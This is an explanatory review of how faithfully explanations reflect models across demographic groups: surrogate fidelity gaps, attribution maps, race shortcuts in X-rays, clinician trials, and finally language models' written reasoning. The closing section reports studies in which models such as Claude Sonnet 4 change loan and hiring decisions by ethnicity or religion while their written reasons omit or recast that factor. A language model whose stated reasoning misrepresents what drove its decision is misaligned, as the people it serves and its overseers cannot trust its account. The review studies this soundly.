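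The researchers tested two kinds of surrogate that imitate a model for everyone at once, and two methods, LIME and SHAP, that explain one prediction at a time. LIME creates thousands of slightly altered copies of a person's data, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula that gives the closest copies the most weight. The table shows LIME's fidelity gaps, in percentage points of agreement, when the complex model was a neural network.

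| Data | Prediction | Groups | Maximum gap from average | Mean gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (48,842 people) | Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| LSAC (20,427) | Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| MIMIC (21,139) | Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism (6,150) | Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The paper's summary reports that fidelity differs by up to 7% between groups and falls up to 21% below the average, but the detailed results include larger gaps between groups, such as the 20.6 points for income. Overall fidelity was above 85% throughout, so the averages alone would have looked reassuring.

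The group with the least accurate explanations isn't always a minority. With two groups, that group's gap from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the population. The income figures for these gaps are 6.9 and 20.6, so the group with less accurate explanations made up about two-thirds of the population.

SHAP had no fidelity gap when it used every feature, because its values add up to the model's output for each person. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the explanation to fewer features, as designers often do to make explanations easier to read.

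In the intensive care data, the size of the gap depends on how the researchers measured agreement. When a decision tree imitated a logistic regression, a simple linear model, agreement differed by only 1.2 points between women and men. The gap was 8.1 points when the researchers measured fidelity by AUC, which here is how well the tree's scores separate the patients the model flags from those it doesn't. The corresponding gap in the model's own performance was 3.6 points, so the explanations were more unequal than the predictions.

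### When a fair-looking surrogate hides an unfair model

The paper also proves how a surrogate can misrepresent a difference in decisions between groups. The residual for each person is the surrogate's output minus the model's:

E(xᵢ) = B(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Averaging both sides within each group, then subtracting one group's average from the other's, gives

parity gap of E = parity gap of B + (mean ε in group A − mean ε in group B)

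The surrogate reproduces the model's demographic parity gap (the difference between the two groups in the share of people the model flags) only if the mean residual is the same in both groups.

In the following invented example, each group has 100 people.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 40 | 20 | 20 points |
| Surrogate flags | 30 | 30 | 0 points |
| Model flags, surrogate doesn't | 10 | 0 | |
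| Surrogate flags, model doesn't | 0 | 10 | |
| Mean residual | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

The difference in mean residuals exactly cancels the model's 20-point gap, so the surrogate appears to satisfy demographic parity. An auditor who measured the fidelity gap by agreement would also find nothing wrong, because agreement is 90% in both groups. The problem is visible only in the direction of the surrogate's errors, which is opposite in the two groups.

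A surrogate can also match the model's overall flag rate for a group while misrepresenting its decisions about individuals. If the surrogate wrongly flagged ten people in one group and wrongly cleared ten others, its mean residual for that group would be zero, even though it would have misrepresented the model's decisions for 20 people.

The same algebra applies to missed disease if the averages include only patients who have the disease. If the model detects 80% of cases in one group and 60% in another, a surrogate that flags 70% of the diseased patients in each group would hide the difference. Checking for this requires the true diagnoses.

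### When fidelity gaps arise

Dai and colleagues looked for differences in explanation quality between demographic groups, using data on credit, student performance and reoffending. They tested 162 combinations of dataset, model, explanation method and quality measure, and 30 of them (18.5%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold.

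In a test that adds noise to low-ranked features, 11 of 36 comparisons showed a significant fidelity gap between groups, and seven of the 11 involved neural networks rather than logistic regression. This pattern makes sense because many explanation methods approximate the model with a linear formula, which is less accurate for complicated models.

Each significance test compared five averages per group, one from each of five random splits of the same dataset. The splits overlap, so a low p-value shows that the gap recurred across splits, but it is weaker evidence that the gap would recur with new people.

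Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) investigated the causes in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*. They simulated data for 20,000 people in two groups, changed one property at a time, and measured how closely LIME's explanations matched the model in each group (their fidelity). The table shows the largest mean gap in fidelity between the groups for each property. All four gaps occurred with neural networks.

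| Property of the data | Largest fidelity gap |
|---|---|
| One group supplies few training cases | 1.6 points |
| The training data omit part of one group's range | 4.5 points |
| The same features imply different risks in each group | 27.6 points |
| The model lacks a feature that affects the outcome | 1.6 points |

The 27.6-point gap occurred when the outcome depended on group membership but the model didn't have it as an input. With group membership included, the gap was 5.9 points. But in the simulations where group membership added nothing to the other features, including it generally made the gap larger.

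The fidelity gap could be small even when the model was less accurate for one group. As the relationship between features and outcome diverged between the groups, the accuracy gap grew for both logistic regression and the neural networks, but the fidelity gap for logistic regression was no more than 0.55 points. LIME could approximate the logistic regression model almost equally well in both groups, even as that model became less suitable for one of them.

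The results on real income data were less clear than the simulation results. Including gender in the model increased the fidelity gap, the opposite of what happened in the simulation where features had different meanings for each group. Training on a fuller range of men's working hours narrowed the gap for some models and widened it for others. The simulations show possible causes, but an auditor can't use them to predict the size or direction of a gap.

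Making a model fairer doesn't reliably make its explanations equally accurate for every group. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* retrained the neural network on the bar exam data to make its decisions more equal between racial groups. For a decision tree that imitated the network, the gap in agreement between groups then fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but the gap in AUC rose from 5.8 to 7.0 points.

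### Deletion and insertion tests

An attribution map makes no predictions, so researchers have to test its fidelity by changing the image. In a deletion test, they remove pixels from highest to lowest attribution and record the model's probability at each step. If the map is accurate, the probability should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. In this test, the probability should rise quickly if the map is accurate.

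Each test's score is the area under the curve it produces. Low deletion scores and high insertion scores are good. Researchers call both areas AUC, but they are unrelated to the AUC that measures how well a model ranks patients.

*Are Explanations Faithful Across Skin Tones?*, a 2026 dermatology study, uses both scores to compare explanations between skin-tone groups. It tests two foundation models, which are large models that learn general patterns from many images before being adapted to a task. DINOv3 learned from everyday images, while PanDerm, introduced in *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (2024), is specific to skin disease.

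With Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps, DINOv3 showed a significant fidelity gap between skin-tone groups, but which group had the less accurate explanations depended on which of the two metrics was used. PanDerm had no statistically significant fidelity gap and smaller differences in accuracy.

### How the direction can reverse

A reversal can occur even when the maps are equally good. Suppose the maps rank the pixels correctly in both groups, but the model's probabilities in group B are always two-thirds of those in group A. The table gives the probabilities at five points in each test and their average, which is a simple version of the score.

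| Share of pixels removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, group A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Deletion, group B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Insertion, group A | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Insertion, group B | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Group B has the better deletion score and group A has the better insertion score, but only because the model is less confident in group B. After dividing each score by the model's probability for the full image, both groups score 0.33 for deletion and 0.70 for insertion.

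Lower confidence is only one possible explanation for the DINOv3 result. Another is that the two tests can favour different kinds of map. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that insertion tends to favour broader maps, and avoids ranking methods by insertion alone. If lesions or their maps were broader in one skin-tone group, insertion could favour that group.

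Kowsar and colleagues found a similar conflict between attribution methods. On one vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score. But its deletion score was 0.138, about twice the 0.068 for a version of integrated gradients.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, lists three details of the test that can also affect the result: the size of the altered pieces, what replaces them, and whether the researchers track the probability of the predicted class or the true one. Each could affect skin-tone groups differently. For example, a black patch changes light skin more than dark skin, and the predicted and true classes differ more often in a group where the model makes more errors.

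### What a single fidelity number can hide

With a model like DINOv3, researchers could reach opposite conclusions about which skin-tone group gets worse explanations, depending on whether they reported only deletion or only insertion. Averaging the two scores would not resolve this, because opposite gaps could cancel and make the explanations look equally accurate.

PanDerm's result is more encouraging, but the lack of a significant gap doesn't prove that its explanations were equally accurate for every group. Comparisons between skin-tone groups can be very imprecise. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026), which also tested DINOv3, reported a gap in balanced accuracy of 18 percentage points between the best and worst skin-tone groups, with a 95% interval from 5 to 31 points. A fidelity gap measured on a similar number of images could be just as uncertain. Two models are also too few to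 show whether PanDerm did better because it was trained on skin images.

An auditor can make the comparison more informative by reporting deletion and insertion scores for each group with confidence intervals, both raw and divided by the probability for the full image. Removing pixels in random order would give a useful baseline for how quickly the probability falls in each group without using the map. If one group still scores better on deletion and the other on insertion after these checks, the results don't support a general claim that either group receives more accurate explanations.

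## Can a reader of explanations tell that a model relies on race or another shortcut?

An attribution map can expose a shortcut only if the reader recognizes what the map shows. Race is a hard case because models can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but clinicians normally can't. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from several kinds of scan.

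| Scan | AUC on the same collection | AUC on other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.96–0.99 | 0.89–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.92 | – |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 or 0.91 | – |
| Mammogram | 0.84 or 0.91 | – |

The chest X-ray models distinguished Asian, Black and White patients, while the other models distinguished only Black and White patients. The paper gives two conflicting figures each for hand X-rays and mammograms. The high AUCs on scans from other hospitals make it unlikely that the models relied on something peculiar to one hospital, such as the style of its labels.

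Banerjee and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for randomly chosen scans, and five radiologists examined them. No anatomical structure consistently stood out, whether the prediction was right or wrong. The models were trained only to predict race, which should have made the cue as easy as possible to find. A diagnostic model's map explains a disease score, and race may be only one of several influences on that score.

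### Tests for simple cues

Black and White patients differ on average in body mass index, breast density and the diseases they have, so a model might infer race from any of these. Banerjee and colleagues tested these possibilities by training models on one suspected cue alone, or by removing the cue from the images.

| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index only | 0.55 |
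| Breast density only | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| List of diagnoses only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Chest X-rays with no disease finding | 0.93–0.94 |
| Chest X-rays with bright areas such as bone dimmed | 0.94–0.96 |

The last row covers only Black patients. None of the cues performed nearly as well as the images, although the researchers acknowledge that a combination of many weak cues might.

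They also looked for where in the image the signal was. They divided each chest X-ray into nine equal patches and trained models with one patch blacked out. The AUC for identifying White patients was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever patch was missing. Models trained on a single patch reached AUCs of 0.60 to 0.88. Images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels gave AUCs of 0.63 to 0.66. Other models did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

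One test suggests that the areas Grad-CAM highlighted contained some of the signal. When the researchers covered these areas, the AUC for Black patients fell from 0.94 to 0.79, according to the detailed results. (The main text reports a smaller drop, with AUCs still above 0.86.) To show that the highlighted areas contained more of the signal than others, the researchers would have to cover other areas of the same size.

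Later research suggests some possible sources of the signal. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite evidence that a model can predict race from the number of pixels in each shade of grey, without their positions, and that technical settings, such as the angle of the X-ray, contribute substantially. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes the differences between two sets of X-rays in words, attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors. But a model may not rely on a difference found between two sets of images.

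### Why a diffuse signal has no location

A count of the pixels at each shade of grey doesn't include where they are, so a model that relies on it doesn't depend on any particular part of the image. Suppose an attribution map divides an X-ray into 256 squares. A lesion in one square adds 1 to the model's score. The image's overall brightness, which happens to be associated with race, adds another 1, spread evenly over all the squares at about 0.004 each. On a coloured map, the lesion would stand out and the rest would look blank, even though half the score came from brightness.

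The map can hide the cue completely if the cue lowers the score. Suppose brightness subtracts 1 from the score for patients in one group and has no effect in the other. For a patient in the first group with the same lesion, the lesion's square has a value of 0.996 and every other square has −0.004. A method that sets negative values to zero, as Grad-CAM does, leaves only the lesion. After rescaling, this map is identical to that of a patient in the second group, and a radiologist would see the lesion correctly marked in both. But the first patient's score is 0 and the second's is 1, so with a threshold of 0.5 the model misses the disease only in the first patient.

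Keeping the negative values and the original units would show that the totals differ, but not why, because no square has an unusual value.

### Shortcuts the reader doesn't know about

Many demonstrations of attribution maps use a shortcut that the researchers already suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the reader has no such suspicion. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. To create a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

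They then checked that each model relied on its artefact. They added the artefact to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class associated with it. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for any of the artefacts.

They tested three families of explanation:

- **Feature attribution** gives each pixel a score. They tested four methods, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.
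- **Concept activation** measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user has chosen and illustrated with examples, such as stripes.
- **Training-point ranking** lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

To compare attribution maps, they used a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for hand X-rays and the hospital tag.

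| Comparison | Three other attribution methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of a tagged image, against an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, against the same ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal models' maps of an untagged image | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the methods can find a visible artefact when the reader examines an image that contains it. The second row shows that the maps also tended to mark the tag when the model ignored it, so a reader who saw the tag highlighted could easily reject a sound model. For dog photographs, the normal models' maps were even closer to the ideal map, at 0.73 to 0.81.

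The third row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and examines only ordinary images. Guided backpropagation gave very similar maps for the two models. The other methods gave maps that differed more, but this helps little when an auditor has only one model. Even with two, the auditor couldn't assume that a difference between their maps meant one model was faulty, since two sound models can produce different maps.

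The blurred background was the artefact most like a diffuse racial signal, and all the attribution methods struggled to detect it even when the researchers knew it was there. Concept activation also struggled with blur, though it produced fewer false alarms than feature attribution. It detected the tag and the stripes only when the researchers tested for those concepts. Training-point ranking was useful only if the auditor already knew which images to examine.

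### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the model might rely on an artefact and told the others nothing. The table gives the median ratings.

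| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who received a warning and saw concept activation explanations tended to reject the spurious model. Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3, which is neutral. But people who saw training-point rankings also gave the normal model a 3.

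Radiologists might do better with X-rays than these participants did with dogs, because they know which parts of an image are medically relevant. That knowledge would help them notice when a model relies on a hospital tag, but it would help much less when the model relies on a racial signal that they can't see in the original image.

### Information that people can't see

An explanation can contain evidence of a shortcut even if nobody notices it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) replaces the human reader with a classifier trained to tell from an explanation whether a model relied on an artefact. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

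They used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes and three artefacts: a small square, a stripe, and noise added to every pixel. For each artefact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each.

| Artefact | Attribution maps, first collection (dSprites) | Attribution maps, second collection (3dshapes) |
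|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The last row matters most for race, because the noise is not confined to one part of the image. The classifier still identified most of the affected models, and nearly all of them on the second collection. On that collection, it did almost as well with maps of images that had no artefact and belonged to unrelated classes. The researchers saw no obvious sign in those maps that a person could have used.

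This result is a good answer to the claim that explanations contain no evidence of unknown shortcuts, but it doesn't give an ordinary auditor a way to find them. Training the classifier took 140 models and required knowing which of them relied on the artefact. The researchers could know this only because they had chosen the artefact and added it themselves. A hospital usually has one finished model. If it knew enough about a suspected shortcut to build a collection like this, it could test for the shortcut directly.

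The two studies also tested different readers, so both results can be correct. Adebayo and colleagues tested what people with no prior knowledge could conclude, while Cardozo and colleagues measured how much information was available to a classifier trained with 140 labeled examples.

### Newer methods for finding shortcuts

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes OSCAR, a method for locating shortcuts that people can't see. It compares the audited model with two others. One is trained to make the same diagnosis using data in which the disease is equally common in each demographic group, and the other is trained to predict the group.

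For every test image, OSCAR makes an attribution map from each model and divides it into regions. It ranks the regions by importance in each image and takes each region's median rank across all images. If the audited model relies on a demographic shortcut, its ranking should resemble the ranking from the model that predicts the demographic group.

Some resemblance is harmless, because the same organ may be relevant to both the disease and the patient's sex. OSCAR therefore also calculates partial correlations, which remove the part of the resemblance that the balanced model accounts for. Suppose the audited model's ranking has a correlation of 0.6 with the group model's and 0.7 with the balanced model's, and those two have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The standard formula gives

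(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.40

so some resemblance remains. If the first correlation had been 0.35 instead of 0.6, the result would be zero.

The researchers tested OSCAR on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. They report that the correlations changed with the strength of the association between group and label in the training data, and that OSCAR could distinguish localized shortcuts from diffuse ones. This is an advance on inspecting maps one at a time. But the auditor must know which demographic attribute to test, have that information for each patient, and train two extra models. The evidence is also correlational, as Achara and colleagues point out.

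*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses shortcuts that a summary of maps across a whole dataset can miss because they change position or occur in only some images. Its method looks for separate groups of images with different shortcuts, but it too uses known demographic attributes.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested software that searches a model's explanations for recurring sounds. The researchers planted five artefacts in training recordings, and models learned four of them as shortcuts. The software clearly identified three of the four but reported the other, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms on models without a shortcut. These results are encouraging for artefacts that have a name and occur at a particular moment, but race in an X-ray has neither property.

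### Encoding race and using it

A model encodes race if someone can predict a patient's race from the model's internal features better than chance. It uses race only if that information affects its output. Suppose a network's last step computes score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + b, where z₁ represents disease and z₂ represents race. If w₂ is zero, the model encodes race but doesn't use it.

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a network they had trained to detect disease also encoded race. They froze the network, replaced its last layer and trained the new layer to predict race. The AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across racial groups. They conclude that such models are likely to use racial cues in their decisions, but the test doesn't establish this, because the new last layer has different weights from the one that produced the diagnoses.

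How strongly models encode race also varies between studies. Sutariya and Petersen found an AUC of only about 0.64 with the same kind of test and the same source of chest X-rays. Their test set had equal numbers of each disease in every racial group, and they had trained the model in ways that earlier research had found to reduce bias. They also cite Glocker and colleagues, who found that diagnostic models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on everyday photographs. A network's features can therefore contain racial information even when no medical training has rewarded its use.

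Removing racial information from X-rays doesn't necessarily reduce performance gaps. Sutariya and Petersen tested this on X-rays from another hospital. Hiding everything outside the lungs reduced the AUC for predicting race from 0.623 to 0.566, but the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups stayed almost the same, at 0.079 compared with 0.078, and diagnosis became less accurate overall. Cropping the image to a rectangle around the lungs removed less racial information, with an AUC of 0.593, but reduced the difference to 0.068 with little loss of accuracy. The researchers give no confidence intervals for these differences, so the improvement may be due to chance.

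### Why encoding does not settle fairness

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, argue that a model can encode a demographic attribute and still be fair. If a disease is more common in one group, even a perfect model's diagnoses contain information about group membership. For example, a correct diagnosis of breast cancer makes it much more likely that the patient is a woman.

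They also argue that a model can be unfair even when its features contain no demographic information. Like equal treatment, the absence of this information implies demographic parity, so the model must make errors when prevalence differs between groups. The two groups' overall error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence, which is 20 percentage points if 40% of one group and 20% of the other have the disease.

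Such a model may also have to score similar patients differently. Suppose most diseased patients in group A have severe disease and most in group B have mild disease. To give both groups the same distribution of features, the model has to represent some mild cases in group B the same way as severe cases in group A. Two patients with equally severe disease could then get different scores because of their group.

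A less strict requirement is that the features have the same distribution among patients with the same true condition. This guarantees equalized odds on the data tested, but it allows the model to encode race and generally conflicts with calibration within each group. Petersen and colleagues point out that either property can disappear on new data. They recommend measuring performance in each group instead of treating the encoding of race as unfair in itself.

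Testing whether a model uses race requires changing the racial information in an image and seeing whether the prediction changes. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) does this with a generative model that produces a version of the patient's X-ray for a different self-reported race. The auditor doesn't need to know where in the image the racial information is. The difficulty is deciding what to change. Petersen and colleagues illustrate this with the example of sex, which affects body shape, organ size and how a disease appears. An image generator might change all of these or only some, and the auditor's conclusion could depend on which ones it changes.

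### A trial with biased models

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help clinicians notice when a model is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether they do in a 2023 randomized study in the medical journal *JAMA*. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the models, and The Hospitalist gives details of the study's design.

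The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first two cases included no AI predictions, the next six included a model's predictions, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see attribution maps with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions.

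Some of the predictions came from deliberately biased models. One gave every patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its maps highlighted features outside the lungs, such as low bone density, that have no direct relevance to pneumonia. Without AI, clinicians were right in 73% of their judgments. The table shows how this accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with maps |
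|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models. Most of the loss came from lower specificity, so the added errors were mainly diagnoses of diseases the patients didn't have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had expected the maps to make the fault obvious, because the maps highlighted only irrelevant areas.

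This large randomized study is strong evidence against relying on clinicians to catch a biased model, partly because the fault it tested should have been easier to see than most. However, the clinicians answered a web survey, were younger than average and saw only a few cases. More practice or specific training might have helped them, as Adebayo and colleagues' warning helped people who used concept activation.

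### Other trials

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians and other users, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and attribution maps. The increase from adding maps was not statistically significant. The experiment tested whether maps make an accurate model more useful, but not whether they help readers detect a biased one.

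Whether people rely on wrong advice may depend on who takes part in the study. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much, and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in. Evidence of this bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues suggests that professional experience isn't always enough to prevent it, since the participants routinely treated patients like those in the trial.

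*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested an intentionally extreme case and found that adding information to an explanation could persuade people to trust a discriminatory model more than they should. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), however, reports a benefit in parole decisions, so the effect may depend on both the kind of explanation and the task.

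A system can withhold unreliable predictions instead of explaining them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) randomly assigned participants to see all of a model's predictions or only those the system didn't withhold. Withholding predictions reduced the overall harm from wrong advice but increased false negatives. In screening, that could mean more missed disease, the harm at issue in the retinal study.

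### Failures in one demographic group

None of these medical trials tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model misses more disease in one demographic group. The trial with the age-biased model comes closest, but that model produced false alarms in older patients, and the reported results don't separate clinicians' accuracy by age group. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* used a more realistic setting, in which doctors examined mannequins representing six patients with sepsis and received safe or unsafe treatment advice from an AI. The cases differed in the source of infection, so the experiment concerned unsafe advice for individual patients rather than unequal performance between groups.

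A gap between groups is harder to notice than a wrong prediction, because it isn't visible in any single case. Suppose a clinician used the retinal model on ten diseased eyes from Indian-origin patients and ten from Caucasian patients, each from a different person. At the measured sensitivities of 77% and 54%, the model would miss about two eyes in the first group and five in the second on average. There is still about a one in five chance that the clinician would see at least as many misses in the first group as in the second. The clinician would also have to find out later that the missed patients had the disease, because no attribution map can reveal it.

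## Do the written reasons of language models hide the same kind of gap?

When a bank asks a language model whether to approve a loan, the model can write out its reasoning step by step, known as a chain of thought, before giving its answer. An auditor could compare these written reasons between demographic groups, as Djoumessi and Berens did with attribution maps. If the model cites the same kinds of facts for everyone, it may appear to treat everyone alike.

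The parallel is limited because attribution maps and written reasoning are produced differently. An attribution map is a measurement, even if a poor one, that a separate method calculates from the model's internal values or its responses to altered inputs. Written reasoning is itself an output that the model generates word by word, as it does the answer, and nothing guarantees that it includes every factor that affected the decision.

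Auditors can also change demographic details more easily in text than in images. Changing a patient's race in an X-ray requires an image generator that may alter other things too, but changing an applicant's religion in a loan application takes one edit. The two versions are otherwise the same, so case mix can't explain a difference in decisions.

### Changing one factor at a time

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used such edits to search automatically for unverbalized biases, which are factors that change a model's decisions but don't appear as reasons in its written reasoning. They use "bias" descriptively, for any systematic shift in decisions caused by a detail of the input. Their method doesn't measure whether a shift is unfair, which depends on the task.

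They tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). Each model decided whom to interview for a software job (1,336 résumés), whose loan to approve (2,500 synthetic applications) and whom to admit to university (1,500 synthetic applications). The search had four main steps:

1. **Suggest factors.** The researchers sorted the applications into ten groups of similar ones and took three from each. A language model read these 30 and suggested factors that might sway a biased person. It did not see the tested model's answers.
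2. **Write pairs.** For each factor, a second model wrote two versions of an application that were meant to differ only in that factor. A third model checked samples of the pairs for other differences, and the researchers dropped 235 of 556 factors as a result. Résumé length failed, for example, because the longer résumés also listed more achievements.
3. **Count flips.** The tested model decided on both versions, and the researchers counted the pairs in which its decision changed.
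4. **Read the reasons.** Another model checked whether the reasoning in the flipped pairs cited the factor as a justification. If it did so in more than 30% of cases, the factor did not count as unverbalized.

To save computing time, the researchers also dropped any factor already cited in the reasoning of more than 30% of responses to the original applications.

The third step uses McNemar's test, which ignores pairs with the same decision and compares the two directions of change. If b decisions flip one way and c flip the other, the test statistic is

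(b − c)² / (b + c)

A factor with no effect should produce about as many flips in each direction. In loan decisions, Claude Sonnet 4 approved the version with a minority ethnicity 6.0 percentage points more often across 1,490 pairs. The reported p-value implies about 150 flips, roughly 120 in favour of the minority version and 30 against it. The test statistic is 90²/150 = 54. If ethnicity had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. The researchers used a much stricter threshold than 5% because they tested many factors.

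Language model outputs are partly random, as the 30 or so flips in the other direction illustrate. Any single flipped pair could be due to chance, so only the imbalance between the two directions is evidence of an effect.

### The same facts with different weight

The table gives an example of each main kind of effect that the researchers found.

| Model and task | Version accepted more often | Difference | Flips in which the reasoning cited the factor |
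|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion | 3.7 points | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 points | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Female | 4.3 points | 10.9% |
| QwQ-32B, hiring | Fluent in Spanish | 4.0 points | 11.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal writing | 4.4 points | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, loans | Flawless English | 3.5 points | 1.0% |

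The two applications in the religion example differed only in one sentence about the applicant's faith. Both responses discussed the same debt-to-income ratio. One described it as an insurmountable problem and rejected the loan, while the other described it as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness.

In another pair of applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him when the application described him as Caucasian, citing the income as a sign of possible fraud. It approved him when the application described him as African American, and its reasoning described the same figure as "a strong income level".

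A list of the facts cited would include the income in both cases, so it would miss the difference. This is the closest parallel to the rescaled attribution maps, which can match between two patients even when the evidence for one is half as strong. The written reasons do show how the model described each fact, but that is informative only when compared with the paired version. A loan officer would see only one of the two responses, and either could seem reasonable.

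The parallel doesn't extend to error rates. The applicants are synthetic, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid their loans, and the study can't show which decisions were wrong or whether the model satisfied equalized odds. It measures whether the same application gets a different decision, not whether a model makes more errors in one group, such as missing more disease.

### Direction and possible causes

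Across six of the models, Arcuschin and colleagues found 22 unverbalized effects that favoured women and 21 that favoured racial, ethnic or religious minorities, with none in the opposite direction. The few effects they found in the seventh model, Grok, favoured the same groups. These counts overstate the number of separate findings, because the researchers often tested one attribute in several ways, such as by changing a pronoun, a first name or a job title.

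They suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination against these groups, but did not test this. The hiring task also covered only one occupation, so the preference for women might not hold for jobs where women are the majority.

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 points. The paper reports that 67% of the 52 effects have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. The rest are not necessarily doubtful, because the researchers calculated the intervals with a formula for two independent samples, which ignores the pairing. McNemar's test uses the pairing and is the better guide here.

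### Factors that the reasoning did mention

Most of the factors that changed decisions appeared in the reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which had extra training in reasoning, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model built from the same base. In the loan task, 99 factors had a significant effect on QwQ's decisions, and 96 of them appeared in its reasoning often enough to pass the 30% threshold. For the ordinary model, 104 of 107 did. The share was about 97% for both, so the reasoning training did not make the written reasons noticeably more complete.

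This share is less reassuring than it sounds, because a factor cited in 31% of flips counts as verbalized even though the reasoning omits it in the other 69%. A factor also counts as verbalized when the reasoning dismisses it. Grok's reasoning sometimes called an applicant's background "irrelevant to financial underwriting", which would count even if the background had changed the decision.

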